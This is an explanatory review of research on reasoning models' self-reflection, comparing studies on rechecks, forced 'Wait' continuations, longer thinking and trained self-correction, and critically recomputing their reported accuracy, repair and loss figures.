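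In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (February 2025) published human labels for 1,236 traces from early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a preview version of QwQ. More than half of the traces were outside mathematics, with 373 in programming, 154 in the natural sciences and 147 in general reasoning. The annotators, who had master's degrees or doctorates, judged 30% to 40% of reflections effective, and the rate was highest in mathematics.

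He and colleagues called a reflection effective if it led to the right answer, even if it changed nothing. They had also screened the traces for likely errors before the annotators saw them. Traces with likely errors contain more mistakes for reflection to find, but they also end with right answers less often, so the screening could have raised or lowered the figure.

### Cutting the rechecks out

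If rechecks almost never change the answer, removing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B. They trained a small model to recognize lines that contain a candidate answer, and used it to end each trace at the first such line. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. That drop of 3.8 points is close to the earlier accuracy gap between the model's first candidates and its final answers, which were 3.5 points more accurate.

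| Problem set | First candidate in full trace | Trace stopped at first candidate | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.7% |

The averages match closely, but the results on individual benchmarks differ in both directions. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the stopped traces were more accurate than the first candidates. In some of these cases, the model may already have had the right answer and only needed to write it out properly, which would support the suspicion that some of the repairs are extraction errors. Alternatively, the detector may have missed the first candidate and let the model continue to a later one.

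On the competition problems, the stopped traces did worse than the first candidates, by up to 3.8 points. The detector may have flagged an intermediate number as an answer and interrupted the model while it was still solving the problem. If so, part of the accuracy lost by stopping is unrelated to rechecking. But on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, stopping lowered accuracy by 3.0 and 3.3 points even though the stopped answers beat the first candidates, so reflection does seem to repair some errors there.

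Kang and colleagues then tried to keep the useful reflections. A second small model predicted from the problem alone whether reflection would help. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. With more cautious settings, the method saved 12.0% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about one point.

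Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks but not rethinks. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, their program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every detected recheck shortened traces by 11% to 13%. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ and 2.5 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Qwen3-8B lost more accuracy when it was stopped at the first candidate answer than when its rechecks were suppressed, and Long and colleagues suggest this is because stopping removes valuable rethinks. But stopping also removed far more text. For each 1% of tokens saved, accuracy fell by about 0.13 points with stopping and 0.12 points with suppressing rechecks. This comparison gives no sign that rethinks contribute more to accuracy per token than rechecks do.

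In a more selective version, the program looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in its collection and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Qwen3-8B's traces became 8.6% shorter and its average accuracy rose by 0.5 points. QwQ gained 0.6 points, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 0.9. Differences this small may be due to chance. Qwen3-8B's largest gain, 3.1 points on the AMC problems, amounts to five of 160 traces.

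These experiments suggest that many rechecks are dispensable but that removing all of them loses some real repairs.

### A claim that later solutions do harm

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *FoE*, where they argue that a model's first solution is usually its best and that later ones mislead it more often than they help. They compared first and later solutions from five models on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to their summary, later solutions turn a correct first solution into an incorrect answer with a probability of up to 21.2%.

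Jiang and colleagues left out every trace that was right throughout before calculating their percentages. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, 15.5% of the remaining traces went from right to wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 79.1% stayed wrong. The 15.5% isn't the chance of losing a right first answer, because the total excludes the traces that kept one.

The table includes every trace that started wrong, so the repair rate can still be calculated exactly. It is 5.4 / (5.4 + 79.1), or 6.4%. Across all ten combinations of model and task, it ranges from 1.1% to 8.2%.

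The loss rate requires an assumption about the missing traces. Jiang and colleagues report elsewhere that Qwen3-8B answered 61.1% of the 2025 AIME correctly. Suppose this also holds for the traces in the table. Then 38.9% of all traces ended wrong, and these correspond to 94.6% of the traces in the table (15.5% + 79.1%). The table therefore covers 38.9 / 94.6, or about 41%, of all traces. For every 1,000 traces, that gives:

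| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 589 | 64 | 653 |
| Wrong at first | 22 | 325 | 347 |
| Total | 611 | 389 | 1,000 |

The loss rate is 64 out of 653, or 9.8%. The summary's figure of 21.2%, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on GPQA-Diamond, becomes 10.6% under the same calculation. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, the rate rises from 18.3% to 21.0% because fewer of its traces were correct throughout. The ten converted loss rates range from 6% to 21%.

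Correcting the denominator doesn't remove the conflict with Kang and colleagues. The missing traces contain neither losses nor repairs, so losses still outnumber repairs in every combination. On these figures, later solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 65.3% to 61.1%, whereas Kang and colleagues found a rise from 67.9% to 70.8% for the same model and problems.

A token limit could explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues stopped traces at 16,000 tokens in their main experiments, while Qwen3-8B's full traces on the 2025 AIME averaged about 23,000 tokens in Kang and colleagues' stopping test. If the limit also applied to the counts, a model could find the right answer, keep checking and run out of tokens before submitting it. The trace would look like a loss even though the model never changed its answer.

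Jiang and colleagues also don't specify whether "wrong" at the second stage refers to the final answer or to any later solution. The table's caption refers to an appendix, but the appendix describes a different experiment, in which the researchers cut off correct solutions partway through and had Qwen3-8B complete each one 100 times. When they cut off the first solution, fewer than 1% of the completions ended with a wrong answer, compared with about 18% for later solutions. The figure below 1% is hard to reconcile with a loss rate near 10%, but this experiment used different problems, all of which the model had already solved correctly.

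Jiang and colleagues also tested early stopping, which should raise accuracy if later solutions lower it overall. Their method interrupts the model every few steps, asks for an answer in four different wordings, and stops if the sampled answers agree closely enough. Used alone on the 2025 AIME, it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 45% but raised its accuracy only from 61.1% to 61.3%, although the counts had implied that later solutions lowered accuracy by about four points. Across seven models and five problem sets, stopping never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

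There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The stopping rule acts only when the model's answers have settled, which happened on about 62% of problems in a test on Qwen3-8B, and losses may be concentrated among the rest. The reported changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points also look wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe averaging three runs, and with 30 AIME problems that average can change only in steps of 1.1 points, so they would have needed more runs than they report to get smaller changes.

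Kang and colleagues' finding of a small net gain is better supported because they define each transition, compare first candidates directly with final answers, and get a similar result from their stopping test. Jiang and colleagues' counts may still reflect a real danger for models with a tight token limit.

### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Traces | What the researchers counted | Result |
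|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Eight models, mathematics | Transitions between candidate answers | Over 90% confirmatory, repairs mostly under 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, mathematics | Answers before and after a closing check | Five format repairs by R1, no repairs and three losses by QwQ |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five models, mathematics and science | First and later solutions, without traces that were right throughout | 13.0% to 21.2% losses, 0.9% to 7.1% repairs |
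| Long and colleagues | Four models, mathematics | Rechecks of earlier results | 85% to 95% confirmatory |
| He and colleagues | Early reasoning models, several subjects | Reflections that led to a right answer | 30% to 40% effective |

These methods can give very different results for the same trace. Suppose a model working on the school-trip problem adds 48 and 27 to get 65, then rechecks the sum and corrects it to 75. It then reaches the right total of 91 and checks it three times without changing it.

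For this trace, Kang and colleagues would count three confirmatory reflections and no repairs. Long and colleagues would count four rechecks, one of which made a correction, a rate of 25%. Chen and colleagues would record a correct answer both before and after the final check. Jiang and colleagues would exclude the trace from their percentages, and the annotators in He and colleagues' study would probably judge the correction from 65 to 75 effective.

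These studies all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not carry over to stronger models. Among the eight models Kang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the most accurate first candidate answers, at 89.1%, and gained the least from reflection.

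## What happens when a model is made to think longer?

Forcing a reasoning model to continue after it tries to stop sometimes raises its accuracy a little. Forcing it to continue even longer then leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it, and weaker models tend to lose the most. Researchers often plot these results on the same curve as results from shortened traces, but the two interventions test different things.

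### Budget forcing and the first claims for it

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in January 2025 with s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1,000 traces. Each time the model produces its end-of-thinking marker, budget forcing can replace the marker with "Wait", and the model continues from everything it has written so far. Budget forcing can also end a trace early by inserting the marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:" to get the model's current best answer.

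The main claim was that budget forcing could raise s1-32B above its ordinary performance, from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, or from 15 to 17 of 30 problems. Adding "Wait" twice gave 16 correct answers. Two additions also raised the GPQA-Diamond score by four of 198 questions and left the MATH-500 score at 93.0%. These are net changes, so they could hide correct answers that became incorrect if an equal number of incorrect answers were fixed. Accuracy leveled off at six additions, and the researchers warned that too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

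The published curve looked more impressive because it also included shortened traces. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) separated the shortened traces from the rest and found that most of the slope came from the shortening. A lower length limit makes the model answer more problems before it has solved them, which reduces accuracy. Models not trained on reasoning traces showed the same slope.

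When "Wait" was added to s1-32B up to seven times, accuracy rose at the fourth addition and fell at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answers to the same few problems. Wu also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger counterpart to the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. It got 70 of 90 answers right across three runs on the 2024 AIME. After one "Wait", 89 answers were the same and 70 were still right, so the one that changed must have gone from one wrong answer to another. After a second "Wait", more than half of the responses repeated the previous one word for word.

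### Forty more rounds

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) forced a much longer series of revisions in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They gave 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 to five models: three R1-Distill models of different sizes, a preview version of QwQ, and LIMO, which was trained on a small set of reasoning traces. After each model finished a solution, the researchers removed its final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model rated as the more likely next word. They did this 40 times.

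| Model | Wrong answers the model kept | Accuracy over the 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | Rose, then fluctuated |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70% | Rose, then fluctuated |
| LIMO | 54% | Rose, then fluctuated |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58% | Fell |
| QwQ preview | 32% | Fell |

Repairs stayed below 10% for every model. In the three models that improved, repairs outnumbered losses but stopped growing after about ten rounds. In the other two, losses outnumbered repairs.

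Zeng and colleagues don't make clear whether the 10% is a share of all problems or only of those the model first got wrong. On either reading, QwQ changed most of its wrong answers but seldom corrected them. It initially solved about 42% of the problems, so if it corrected fewer than 10% of all problems, it corrected less than about 17% of its wrong answers. It kept another 32% of its wrong answers, so roughly half or more must have turned into different wrong answers.

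The researchers also compared 40 rounds of revision with independent attempts at the same problems. For the same number of tokens, the independent attempts were more likely to include at least one right answer. This suggests that a model gains less from continuing a finished trace than from starting again, although someone still has to pick the right answer from the attempts.

### Does longer thinking only add randomness?

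In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy rises and then falls as models think longer. They tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained by DeepSeek on R1's reasoning traces. The smallest scored 82.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when it used an average of 385 thinking tokens. Its accuracy reached 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000.

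One explanation is that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning. Some added variation can produce more correct answers, but too much leaves few correct, just as an archer who always aims a little to the left of the target will hit it sometimes if the arrows scatter more, but rarely if they scatter too widely.

The mathematical version puts answers on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance v, and its center lies at distance d from the right answer. The score is another bell curve, centered on the right answer, with variance s². Then:

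average score = 1/√(2π(s² + v)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + v)))

As v grows, the exponential part rises because more answers reach the region that scores well, but the fraction in front falls because the answers are spread more thinly. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average score peaks at v = d² − s². With d = 3 and s² = 1, for example, the average score rises from 0.030 at v = 1 to a peak of 0.081 at v = 8, then falls to 0.059 at v = 35. If d is no larger than s, any extra variance lowers the score.

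Extra variance should help on problems where the model's usual answer is wrong and hurt on problems where that answer is right. For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion.

The model shows that accuracy can rise and then fall without any improvement in reasoning, but it fits mathematics problems poorly because they give no credit for being close. If the right answer is 91 and a reasoning model usually answers 81, scattering its answers around 81 helps only if it makes 91 more likely. If extra thinking replaced some AIME answers with random whole numbers from 0 to 999, only one replacement in a thousand would be right on average, and accuracy would fall from the start.

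The argument is more plausible if the right answer was already the model's second choice, since added randomness would sometimes select it. But the same randomness would also select wrong second choices on problems the model was getting right, and at 82.2% accuracy there are far more of those. Accuracy could rise five points this way only if randomness changed a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In that case, the model would already have some useful information about which of its answers are right.

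The direct evidence is entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same output and grows as its outputs vary more. The researchers sampled several answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model after each "Wait". On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. Entropy then climbed to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, where accuracy was 78.3%.

That last pair of numbers is hard to reconcile if entropy measures disagreement about the answer. The right answer comes up 78.3% of the time, so an entropy of 3.0 bits would require the other 21.7% to be spread evenly over about 1,300 different wrong answers per problem. If the entropy is in nats, which are also common, the number would be about 90,000. The paper's formula uses the probability of the text the model writes, so the measurement probably includes differences in how the model words the same answer.

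Results from other models also suggest that variance isn't the whole explanation. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, LIMO dropped its wrong answers slightly more often than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did, yet LIMO's accuracy rose and the other model's fell. Accuracy depends on what the answers change to as well as how often they change. Longer thinking can also make a model more settled on an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case where gpt-oss-20b was unsure of a factual question at first, then grew confident in an invented answer as it reasoned. Across its traces, wrong final answers appeared earlier and recurred more often when the model thought for longer.

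Some gains also look too large to be explained by added randomness. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) took 128 samples for each problem of the 2025 AIME. Its model rarely solved a few of the problems in short traces but solved them reliably in very long ones. Scattering answers more widely could make a model occasionally solve a problem it had never solved, but not solve it reliably. The model used a method that carries only part of its earlier text forward, so this doesn't show that ordinary forcing would do the same.

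A model's earlier text may be part of the problem. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) forced two R1-Distill models to continue thinking, in some runs more than 100 times. With ordinary budget forcing, average accuracy on five benchmarks peaked after two forced continuations, at 7% above normal for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 9% for the 7-billion one. When the researchers kept only the question, the first round of thinking and the shortest later round in the model's memory, the smaller model stayed about 14% above its normal accuracy after 100 or more continuations, and the larger one at least 9.5% above.

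This method's success suggests that extra rounds don't inevitably make answers more random. Metel and colleagues suspect that a long record of contradictory attempts makes it hard for a model to follow any one line of reasoning. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it also selects for short rounds, which are more often right. The final answer also depends directly on only two or three rounds, however many the model has written.

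The decline isn't universal either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer, and its researchers had to design new tasks to produce a decline. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no large models. Their explanation may account for part of the late decline in small models, but there is only weak evidence that the early gains are an illusion.

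### The reported crossover at 7,000 tokens

Zhou and colleagues give the most precise account of when further thinking becomes harmful. On 60 AIME problems, they report that correct-to-incorrect flips begin to outnumber incorrect-to-correct ones at about 7,000 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and about 5,000 for s1-32B. On MATH-500, this happens at 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest. This pattern is plausible, since a model solves an easy problem sooner, and any later change to a correct answer makes it wrong.

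However, the numbers can't support it. Besides the impossible counts described earlier, the flip table lists 24 repairs and 79 losses from 12,000 tokens onward, a net loss of 55 answers. But the model had only about 33 right answers at that point, and its reported accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, or about half a problem. The table also lists 94 flips from 16,000 tokens onward, although 16,000 was the largest budget tested.

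The researchers say they made the model's output deterministic, so each accuracy score should correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 60 problems. But the reported peak of 55.8% would be 33.5 correct answers.

They also compared forced traces with traces the model had lengthened on its own, to show that forcing hadn't created the effect. The unforced sample contained 560 traces, 500 from MATH-500 and 60 from AIME. The accuracies reported for its four length groups average about 55%. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues report 94.3% on MATH-500 for what appears to be the same model. At that rate, the model would get about 84% of the 560 right even if it failed every AIME problem.

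Zhou and colleagues also read 80 losses from the same data by hand. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text became repetitive or unfocused.

Their example of explicit reconsideration doesn't match the competition. They describe problem 7 of the 2024 AIME as a combinatorics problem whose correct answer, 220, the model changed to 198. There were two AIME exams in 2024, and problem 7 isn't combinatorics on either. On the first, it asks for the largest real part of a complex expression, and the answer is 540. On the second, it asks about the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1, and the answer is 699. Explicit reconsideration may well be a common way to lose a correct answer, but the figure of 54 out of 80 isn't good evidence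 for it.

### Why long traces are often wrong

When models are not forced to think longer, their long traces are usually less accurate than their short ones. Comparing these traces is simpler than forcing longer thinking, but it provides little evidence about whether length caused the errors.

Models write more on harder problems. Suppose a model uses 4,000 tokens on each of 100 easy problems and solves 90% of them, then uses 12,000 tokens on each of 100 hard problems and solves 40%. Its long traces are right less than half as often as its short ones, even if the model never changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

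Comparing traces on the same problem removes this bias, but an early mistake could still make a trace both longer and more likely to be wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled from s1-32B until every AIME trace was below a chosen length, and accuracy fell as they allowed longer traces. Zeng and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem and found that, for problems with both right and wrong solutions, the right ones were shorter on average for every model and benchmark they tested. In both studies, the model may have finished quickly when it started on the right track, and backtracked and tried again when it went wrong.

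Forced revision helps distinguish these explanations. When Zeng and colleagues made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B continue from their shortest and longest solutions, the short ones improved significantly and the long ones improved less. If length itself were the problem, extending the short solutions should not have helped, so some of them had apparently stopped too soon.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", tests the effect of length in two ways. It sorts eight unforced traces per question by length, and it also forces traces to continue past their natural end. If accuracy changes with length only in the unforced traces, the change probably comes from which traces happen to run long rather than from the extra thinking.

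### What forcing shows about unprompted reflection

Forcing a model to continue its reasoning trace tests it after it has done whatever checking it would have done and is ready to answer. The remaining errors may be ones it can't detect, while correct answers can still be changed to incorrect ones. The added "Wait" may also suggest that something is wrong. Correct-to-incorrect flips after forced continuation show that a model can be moved off a correct answer, but they don't show how often it would have abandoned that answer unprompted.

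A lack of gains doesn't show that longer reasoning is useless. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt, and the model learned to stop early. Adding "Wait" up to four times made it write about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its accuracy didn't change when it had plenty of room to finish. The original model improved steadily when it had room to reason at its own pace.

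In the same study, adding "Wait" under a total limit of 4,000 tokens cut the trained model's AIME accuracy by 36.1 points. Most of this drop probably came from traces that ran out of tokens before the model could restate its answer. A flip count would include these traces as correct-to-incorrect flips even if the model never changed its answer.

Cutting traces short gives better evidence about unprompted reflection, because the model writes everything before the cut on its own. Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the original Qwen3.5-4B at several limits and asked for an answer, leaving finished traces unchanged. *ThinkBit* (2026) does the same with Qwen3-1.7B and with versions of it whose parameters are heavily compressed.

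| Thinking limit (tokens) | Qwen3.5-4B, AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | A compressed Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not tested | 74.2% | 42.2% |
| 2,000 | not tested | 77.0% | 43.6% |
| 4,000 | 9.4% | 82.4% | 44.4% |
| 8,000 | 21.7% | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| 16,000 | 45.6% | 90.0% | 39.2% |
| 32,000 | 69.4% | not tested | not tested |
| 64,000 | 79.4% | not tested | not tested |

The two intact models show no sign of a point where their own thinking becomes harmful on average, but the compressed model does. Its right answers fell from 222 at 4,000 tokens to 196 at 16,000, so it lost 26 more correct answers than it gained. Damage to a model can apparently make its later reasoning do more harm than good, perhaps because the damaged model makes more mistakes when it reworks a problem.

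Averages like these can hide many individual losses. To find them, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut reasoning traces after every line, added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and had the model answer. They counted a loss whenever any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, five models lost a correct answer on 3.9% to 7.8% of all questions.

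This method counts lucky guesses as correct answers, and more cuts mean more chances to guess. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten separate points would be right at least once on 94% of questions, and by this measure would lose a correct answer on 69%. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't explain their results, because losses were more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). That makes pure guessing less likely. But open-ended questions may also be harder and produce longer traces, and a model that switches between two answers can give the right one several times before ending on the other.

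## What happens when a finished answer is sent back for review?

Reviewing a finished answer can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the model, the wording of the request and the share of first answers that were right. Conventional models from 2023 mostly lost accuracy. Researchers have since trained models to keep far more of their correct answers, and at least one newer reasoning model hardly changes its answers.

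### Review with and without the answer key

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models did better after criticizing and revising their own work. Huang and colleagues found that two of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model revised an answer only if the key showed that it was wrong, so it could not change a correct answer to an incorrect one, and accuracy could not fall.

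Huang and colleagues repeated this set-up with up to two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On CommonSenseQA, the model corrected 57% of its wrong answers. This is only slightly more than the half it would have corrected by randomly picking an untried option in each round, since each question has five options.

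The researchers then took away the key, so the models had to review every answer and decide for themselves whether to change it.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
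| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these drops are tiny. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84% to 83% amounts to two questions. Other drops are far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 must have lost at least half of its correct CommonSenseQA answers in the first review. Huang and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to the wrong answer choices, which often look relevant to the question.

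The wording of the request also matters. GPT-3.5's prompt, "find problems with your answer", implies that there are some. The researchers tried three requests with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The mildest asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. With that wording, GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell by one question, and Llama-2's fell to 58.0% after one review, compared with 43.5% when it was asked to find problems. None of the requests raised accuracy.

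A review can correct an answer but misidentify the original error. In one GSM8K problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and the bags cost $2 each, so she spends $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave $18. In its review, it wrote that its mistake was saying that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, although the problem says that. It then multiplied 16 by 3/4 and got the right answer.

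Huang and colleagues also argue that earlier studies compared review with weak alternatives. One study asked models to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but made clear only in the review that every concept had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put this instruction in the first request, GPT-3.5's first attempts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

Another problem is that one round of review takes three calls to the model. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, using three calls to generate separate answers and taking a majority vote raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. When copies of the model instead debated by criticizing one another's answers, accuracy reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine responses.

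### Training a model to review

These results come from models that had not been trained to review their answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach this skill to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a conventional Google model, and tested it on MATH-500. After the model's first answer, they told it that there "might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error.

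Before training, review lowered the number of correct answers from 263 to 207. The researchers first tried to fix this by having the model imitate examples of good revision, and the results depended heavily on which examples they chose.

| Training | Right before review | Right after review | Repairs (repair rate) | Losses (loss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 207 | 23 (9.7%) | 79 (30.0%) |
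| The model's own successful repairs | 277 | 206 | 27 (12.1%) | 98 (35.4%) |
| The same, plus correct answers left correct | 268 | 270 | 13 (5.6%) | 11 (4.1%) |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 262 | 271 | 27 (11.3%) | 18 (6.9%) |
| The same, plus correct answers left correct | 275 | 275 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe, the researchers' own method | 300 | 322 | 29 (14.5%) | 7 (2.3%) |

A model given only examples of its own successful corrections learned to revise more, and it changed even more correct answers to incorrect ones than before. Adding examples in which a correct answer stayed correct reduced these errors but also the successful corrections, and in one case eliminated both.

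Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its mistakes or by giving the best first answer it can and never changing it. In practice, the model tended toward the second strategy.

SCoRe works against this in two stages. In the first, the researchers reward correct second answers while holding the first answers close to those of the original model. This gives the model plenty of its own mistakes to practice on. In the second stage, they reward both answers and add a bonus to the second:

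bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

The reward is the usual 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus α if review corrects a wrong answer and minus α if it makes a right answer wrong. Without the α term, the gain from review was 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.4.

Kumar and colleagues write that SCoRe cut the proportion of correct answers the model changed from 15.8% to 1.4%, but those figures are shares of all 500 problems. As a share of correct first answers, the answers that became incorrect fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. Before training, review lowered the number of correct answers by 56, and afterward it raised the number by 22. On these problems, the model mainly learned to leave correct answers alone, since 72 of the 78 answers it gained came from spoiling fewer correct answers and 6 came from fixing more incorrect ones.

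In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from repairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, SCoRe raised an older Gemini model's repairs from 13 to 25 and cut its losses from 8 to 5.

The untrained model's loss rate also depended on the review method. With Self-Refine, in which a model writes feedback on its answer and then revises it, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 8.0% of its correct answers, compared with 30.0% in the original test. Changing the method therefore avoided much of the loss without any training, although the model still lost more correct answers than it gained.

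SCoRe also did well in the kind of equal-compute comparison that Huang and colleagues had asked for. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised the trained model's accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Unlike the 2023 results, these gains showed that unaided review could help, at least in a model trained for it.

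### A second pass over 320,000 answers

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran a much larger test on reasoning models that they had trained themselves. After each finished answer, their added cue told the model to reconsider and think the problem through step by step. Their main model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the mathematics problems came from MATH-500.

The second pass raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 of about 217,000 wrong first answers (23.3%) and changed 23,500 of about 103,000 right ones to wrong (22.8%). Because these rates were nearly equal, accuracy rose only because the first pass had produced more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

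At the same rates, a stronger model that got 800 of 1,000 first answers right would change about 182 of them to wrong answers and correct about 47 of the 200 it had wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 80% to 66.5%.

Something about the second pass made right answers more likely, even though losses and repairs occurred at equal rates. If the second pass had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success as the first, it should have produced equal numbers of losses and repairs, but 68% of the flips were repairs.

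Results on cryptic crosswords were much closer to the resampling baseline, so a fresh attempt at each clue could have produced much the same result. Across 83,200 pairs of answers, the same model corrected 5,380 wrong answers and changed 5,004 right answers to wrong ones. It lost 62% of its right answers, but accuracy rose slightly because more than 90% of the first answers had been wrong.

Larger models gave conflicting results on mathematics.

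| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Repair rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% |

Llama became less accurate after review, even though more than half of its first answers were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that triggering reconsideration when a model is uncertain "reliably improves accuracy".

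The experiment has no second pass without the cue, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the instruction to reconsider and how much from having another try. The cue also includes an instruction to work step by step, which might help even if the model never examined its first answer. Responses were limited to 750 tokens and had to follow a strict format, so some repaired answers may have been marked wrong at first only because the model did not finish or format them properly.

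The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 320,000 came from the same 500 problems, which the model answered eight times for each combination of 20 training stages and four temperature settings. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of zero, repeating a request should give almost the same answer, so the quarter of the pairs produced at that setting would have had hardly any flips without the cue. A proper baseline would have to treat each temperature separately.

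### Does it help to review only uncertain answers?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also asked whether a second pass helps more when the model is uncertain. They measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens and averaged this over the first response. In a larger set of 464,000 mathematics pairs, the most uncertain fifth gained 15.4 points from the second pass, and the rest gained 5.8.

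Uncertain answers are also more often wrong, and that alone could explain most of the difference. Of the most uncertain first answers, 19.7% were right, compared with 35.9% of the others. If both groups had the loss and repair rates from the main experiment, the uncertain group would gain about 14.2 points and the other group about 6.7. These estimates are close to the actual gains, even though the calculation assumes that uncertainty doesn't affect how well the model reviews.

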